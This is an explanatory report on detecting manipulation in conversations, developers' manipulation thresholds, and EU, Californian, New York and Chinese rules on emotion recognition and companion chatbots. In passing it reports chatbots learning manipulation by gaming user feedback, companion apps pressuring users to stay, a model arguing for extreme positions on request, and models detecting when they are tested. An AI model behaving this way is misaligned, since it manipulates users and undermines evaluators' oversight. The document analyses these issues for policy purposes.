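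### Detecting manipulation in conversation

A manipulation detector reads a conversation and warns if someone in it is manipulating someone else. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this, using 220 conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, about half of them manipulative. The model first lists what each person says and does, including any contradictions between their words and actions. It then uses the list to decide whether anyone is being manipulative and which of 11 techniques they are using.

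With this method, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 42%. On average, about 31% of its reports were correct, and it found 20% of the techniques present. When simply asked to reason step by step, the model found 32% of them, but only 21% of its reports were correct. Newer models may do better, though the five students who labelled the conversations agreed only moderately with one another. They had particular trouble with accusation and denial, which also occur in honest quarrels.

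Manipulation is rarer in most conversations than on *Survivor*, so even a much better detector would mostly raise false alarms, as with detecting distress at work. If 1% of conversations were manipulative, and the detector caught 80% of these but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only about 14% of its flags would be right.

The detector also has to read private conversations. A tool meant to protect a woman from a controlling partner would collect her messages, and the partner could install the same tool to monitor her. Khanna and colleagues warn of surveillance without consent, false accusations, and governments or parties using detectors to discredit opponents. They add that a detector could mislabel a vulnerable person as the manipulator. They recommend asking for consent and limiting detectors to high-risk situations such as abuse and fraud.

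Some of these problems are less serious if the detector evaluates only a chatbot's replies. A false alarm then wrongly flags a product rather than a person, such as a husband or colleague. The company running the chatbot usually has the conversation already, so the detector need not give anyone new access to it.

### Tests and thresholds before release

Developers can also test a model for manipulation before releasing it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. In these documents, a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

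Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, which it calls exploratory. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The company first runs early-warning tests. If a model passes an alert level, experts assess how close it is to the threshold. A model that reaches the threshold needs adequate safeguards before public release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds a lower tier to catch significant risks earlier, which applies to weapons, AI research and misaligned models but not to manipulation.

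Other laboratories have treated persuasion differently. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework and said it would address persuasion through its usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic recognised the risk but said it was too poorly understood for a commitment. Companies revise these documents often, so both positions may have changed.

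Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model changed minds more effectively than non-AI material, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models, and that it stayed below the alert level. Comparing each model with the one before can miss a large improvement that builds up through several small ones, none of them significant on its own.

The test also does not measure whether a model will agree to persuade people of something terrible. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. The latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any trick to get around its safeguards. These results are compatible with those of the earlier test,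 which measured how well models persuade rather than whether they try.

Google's rules for accepting a risk also leave room for judgement. The company may take into account that rival models are equally capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. One careless company could lower the standard for the others. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Bengio and colleagues report that testing is also becoming less reliable, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

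### What counting cues would miss

A developer could set a simpler threshold, such as allowing manipulative cues in no more than 5% of a model's replies. Counting cues takes little effort and needs no human subjects. Akbulut and colleagues considered using cues as an early sign of harm if the two were closely linked, but their experiment found no consistent link. A frequency limit could therefore block a model that often tries to make users feel guilty but usually fails, and approve one that makes occasional but successful attempts to turn users against the people around them.

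An average also hides targeting. If a chatbot manipulated 2% of its users in every reply and nobody else, about 2% of its replies would contain a cue, which is well under the 5% limit.

Some manipulation involves none of the eight cues on the list. For example, the most effective manipulative reply to a user's goodbye, "one more thing", relies on curiosity. A chatbot can also mislead someone by calmly leaving out a crucial fact. The tests covered only text, so a frightened or pleading voice would go undetected.

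Google's threshold has the opposite limitation. It concerns harmful outcomes, so it excludes failed attempts, even though these still treat people as targets. A developer would need to measure both attempts and outcomes, and to report results for vulnerable users separately.

### When the operator is the one misusing the system

Active-only sensing, deletion, better rewards and an operator's own detectors all depend on the good will of whoever runs the system. An employer who wants to score workers' moods won't switch on a safeguard that prevents it. Training that narrows accuracy gaps between groups also gives a hostile operator a more accurate tool.

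Developers' thresholds offer limited protection here too. Google's framework defines misuse as threat actors using its models to cause harm, and requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, so it isn't designed to address a company that steers its own users. Training a model to refuse to infer people's traits can stop a customer who rents access to it, but a customer who downloads an open model can train the refusal away.

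The safeguards that work against a hostile operator are those that people control themselves. Someone can rewrite a post before publishing it, mask their voice on their own phone or cover a camera, so the operator never receives the original. These measures require a choice about what to send, which some people don't have. Marta uses her employer's headset, a prisoner has to use the prison's phone, and a traveller wearing a mask will have to take it off at the border.

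## Laws on emotion recognition and manipulation

Marta can't stop her headset from sending her voice to her employer, so her protection depends on laws that bind the people who run the system. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk, and requires transparency about certain others. It applies to providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use it.

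| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, on exploiting vulnerable people, and on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025, with fines since 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties include managing risks, documenting the system, testing its accuracy and having people oversee it. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Omnibus kept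 all the existing bans and added two, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

Breaking a ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €140 million.

The bans are worded briefly, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

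### Manipulation that causes significant harm

The ban on manipulation applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the purpose or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. That behaviour must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

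The European Commission interprets the law as covering manipulation that nobody intended. This includes systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback, as the simulated chatbots trained on user ratings did. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what researchers count as manipulation. If a chatbot invents a deadline to make the man in the office video drop his complaint, the ban would probably not apply if he lost €50, but it might if he lost €20,000. The Commission also considers how many people are affected, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm lasts. A failed attempt can still break the law if significant harm was likely, but a count of manipulative cues would not prove that such harm was likely.

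The guidelines contrast two companies that read their customers' emotions. One tells customers and uses the information to give better support, which the Commission treats as lawful persuasion. The other secretly uses it to offer customers higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. This is manipulation, but the AI Act bans it only if the harm is significant. EU consumer law has no such threshold, so the second company may break that law even if it complies with the AI Act.

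A separate ban protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Like the ban on manipulation, it requires significant harm, but it doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. Extreme poverty and migration status can count as such a situation, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. A companion chatbot that exploits a lonely adult would therefore usually be banned only if it met the stricter test for manipulation, whereas one that exploits a child's attachment could fall under either ban.

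### The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators had doubts about the science behind these systems and saw that workers and students are in a weak position to object.

The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include cars, shops and virtual spaces, and to protect job applicants, contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. A school may track a student's eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but it may not use AI emotion recognition to infer interest or attention, which rules out many classroom tools that claim to detect engagement.

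"Emotion" is broad too, but it excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. Software may record that an employee, such as a newsreader, smiled, but it may not conclude that the employee is happy.

The exceptions are narrow. A system may help an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions, but an employer may not screen staff for burnout, even with good intentions. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer could measure the stress of someone handling dangerous chemicals if that stress posed a specific danger, but couldn't then use the readings to judge the person's performance.

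It is less certain whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes them, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that the ban seems to exclude intentions, such as when software analyses an employee's face in video calls and detects that they intend to resign. The Commission's guidelines, however, include intentions. The Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a tool sold mainly to transcribe meetings.

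### The rules applied to one call centre

Suppose Marta's call centre is in the EU and analyses every conversation. It may not use software to detect anger or other emotions in her voice, which the European Commission gives as an example of a practice banned by the AI Act. Her consent wouldn't change this, because the Act makes no exception for consent.

The Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect their assessment or promotion. Private prompts might qualify, but a monthly report to the employee's supervisor would not. Even private prompts carry some legal risk, since the Act's text has no exception for training.

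The coffee cup that appears when Marta sounds tired is a harder case, because its vendor could argue that tiredness is a physical state and so outside the ban. That argument would be convincing for a system that stops drivers from falling asleep. It is less convincing if "tired" really means that she doesn't sound keen enough, because the Commission warns against evading the ban by calling an emotion an attitude.

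The company may analyse the callers' voices, for example to warn Marta that someone is becoming impatient. It has to tell callers that it does this, and from December 2027 the system must meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Because both voices are on the same line, the company must also make sure that the software doesn't track Marta's emotions. A manager could still compare how angry each agent's callers are by the end of the call. The manager would then be judging Marta by other people's emotions without inferring hers, and the wording of the ban doesn't clearly prevent this.

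Marta also answers customers by chat. The ban doesn't cover software that infers irritation from her words, because written text isn't biometric data, but it does cover software that infers it from her typing rhythm, which is biometric data. Transcripts of her phone calls are less clear-cut, because they begin as recordings of her voice. But a language model that receives only the words isn't processing biometric data. On that reading, her employer could use software to score her words on a call for anger, but not her tone of voice.

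### Why written text falls outside the ban

The wording of the workplace ban does not mention biometric data. The European Commission limits the ban to systems that use such data based on the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems, so that the ban covers the same kind of technology as the high-risk and information rules. It also argues that the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the highest fines. Another argument for the limit is practical, since a ban on all inference of emotions from text might prohibit a program that warns employees before they send a rude email.

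But the reasons for the ban apply to text too. Marta's employer has the same power over her whether it analyses her voice or her messages, and a written "fine" is at least as easy to misunderstand as a spoken one. Text can also reveal a good deal about how positive or negative a speaker is, as Licht's parliamentary transcripts showed. The ban therefore protects workers from one source of inferences but leaves employers text as a cheap alternative.

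The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban could be even narrower. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification, and a recital of the AI Act says the term should be read in light of the GDPR. The Commission applies the AI Act's broader definition. If a court chose the GDPR's, the ban could fail to cover many systems that analyse faces and voices, because software can score a tone of voice without being able to identify the speaker.

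The AI Act classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk whatever data they use, including text. Software that scores Marta's chats for her appraisal will therefore have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems from December 2027. The GDPR already applies to such software, and member states may pass stricter laws to protect workers.

### California's AB 1883

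California's governor approved AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, it bars employers from using an AI-based workplace surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data. A surveillance tool is anything that collects data about employees, including their communications, other than by a person's direct observation. Neural data come from measuring nervous system activity.

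The definition doesn't require biometric data, so on a plain reading California bans the analysis of Marta's chats and transcripts, which the EU ban doesn't cover.

The law is narrower in other respects. It protects only employees, so it doesn't cover pupils and probably doesn't cover job applicants. It restricts employers but not the companies that sell the tools, whereas the EU ban applies to both. It covers public employers, including school districts and the University of California. It exempts some aircraft, defence and national security work where a federal law or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

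The safety exception in California's AB 1883 is badly drafted. The law doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that employers may infer emotions or collect neural data for safety. It could also mean that safety tools are legal only if they do neither, in which case the exception adds nothing. Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance of employees* takes the second view. The difference matters for the SmartCap headband, which detects fatigue from brain waves. EU law doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so its workplace ban doesn't apply to the headband. But the headband collects neural data, so a California employer could use it only if the first reading is right.

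Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. For a call centre with 200 agents who each take 40 calls a day for 20 days, the maximum penalty would be $100,000 if violations are counted per employee and $80 million if they are counted per call.

### What employers and unions wanted

The final law is much narrower than the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in April 2026. That version also barred employers from drawing inferences from how workers walk and from inferring who took part in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. It limited facial recognition to unlocking devices and controlling access to secure areas, and it covered independent contractors. Earlier versions of AB 1883 also banned inferences about traits such as religion, disability and veteran status.

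Business groups objected that security cameras can't turn themselves off during a strike, and that company servers store whatever employees write about protected activity. They also worried about staff surveys in which people volunteer their religion or health status. Local governments feared that a court might apply the bill to key fobs, GPS trackers and ordinary messaging software. These objections were reasonable against a ban on identifying people engaged in protected activity, but they are much weaker against the final text, because a device such as a key fob doesn't infer a person's mood.

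The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that emotion recognition could misread cultural differences and label some ways of speaking as aggressive. It also cited a company that claimed it could build a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to unionise. The final law doesn't clearly stop an employer from using such an index, because wanting to join a union isn't an emotional state. Other labour laws may still apply.

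The unions also lost the right of employees to sue. The Senate Appropriations Committee removed it, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The California Farm Bureau had complained in *Labor and Regulatory Oversight Bills Advance* that the bill would increase the risk of litigation. A later amendment allowed the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law but no longer required it. Public prosecutors can also enforce it. One sentence still lists an employee among those who "may recover a penalty", which may lead to disputes over how much of the right to sue remains.

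### Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

The workplace laws don't protect someone who talks to a companion chatbot at home. In the EU, the manipulation ban can apply, and the European Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent and may cause suicidal behaviour. The ban doesn't cover an app that merely makes itself more appealing and keeps people talking, unless serious harm or unhealthy dependency is likely. A single "one more thing" reply to a goodbye would almost certainly be legal, but thousands of them sent to an already dependent user might break the law, since the Commission takes cumulative effects into account.

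New York and California have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It requires a similar procedure for suicidal thoughts, and a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Users known to be minors must also receive a reminder every three hours to take a break. Unlike AB 1883, the law lets people who have been harmed sue, for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version would have restricted unpredictable rewards meant to keep users engaged, but legislators removed that restriction.

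These state laws deal mainly with suicide and with users mistaking a machine for a person. A companion app can give every required notice and still plead with a user not to leave. Most users already know that they are talking to software, so a reminder may not reduce their attachment much.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would regulate dependence directly. Under the draft, providers could not design services with the goal of replacing social contact or encouraging dependence, and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. They would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ in detail.

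The draft would also require providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and to intervene in extreme cases. Providers can't do that without machine social reasoning, so this protection against emotional manipulation would involve monitoring people's emotions. A company could also use the assessments to identify its most dependent users and keep them.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no fine or order under the AI Act's bans on manipulation or emotion recognition appears to be public. Authorities have been able to impose fines for only 16 months, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls the supervision of the bans highly fragmented. Anyone can complain to the national authority, but a worker has to find out that software is scoring her voice before she can complain about it. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising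 many chatbots made by the same company as the underlying model, which may make it easier to act against a large provider.

The closest precedent is a 2022 decision, made before the AI Act, in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers in recorded calls. It fined the bank and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, ordered it to stop analysing emotions in people's voices. The case shows that ordinary privacy law can protect customers as well as employees, whereas the AI Act's workplace ban protects only employees.

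Regulators have also applied privacy law to companion chatbots. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million for how it handled personal data and for its lack of effective age checks, not for manipulation.

### The EU and California compared

| Practice | EU rule | California rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring an employee's emotions from voice or face | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned from January 2027; scope of safety exception unclear |
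| Inferring an employee's emotions from written text | Outside the ban; high-risk from December 2027 if used to evaluate workers | Banned from January 2027, on a plain reading |
| Inferring a customer's emotions from voice | Allowed if the customer is told; high-risk from December 2027 | AB 1883 doesn't protect customers |
| Inferring a job applicant's emotions from voice or face | Banned, with the same exceptions | Probably outside AB 1883 |
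| Inferring a pupil's emotions from voice or face | Banned, with the same exceptions | Outside AB 1883 |
| Detecting a worker's fatigue from brain waves | Outside the emotion ban | Banned from January 2027, unless the safety exception applies |
| Companion chatbot that pressures users to stay | Banned if significant harm is likely and the other conditions are met | No specific ban in SB 243, which requires notices and a suicide procedure |
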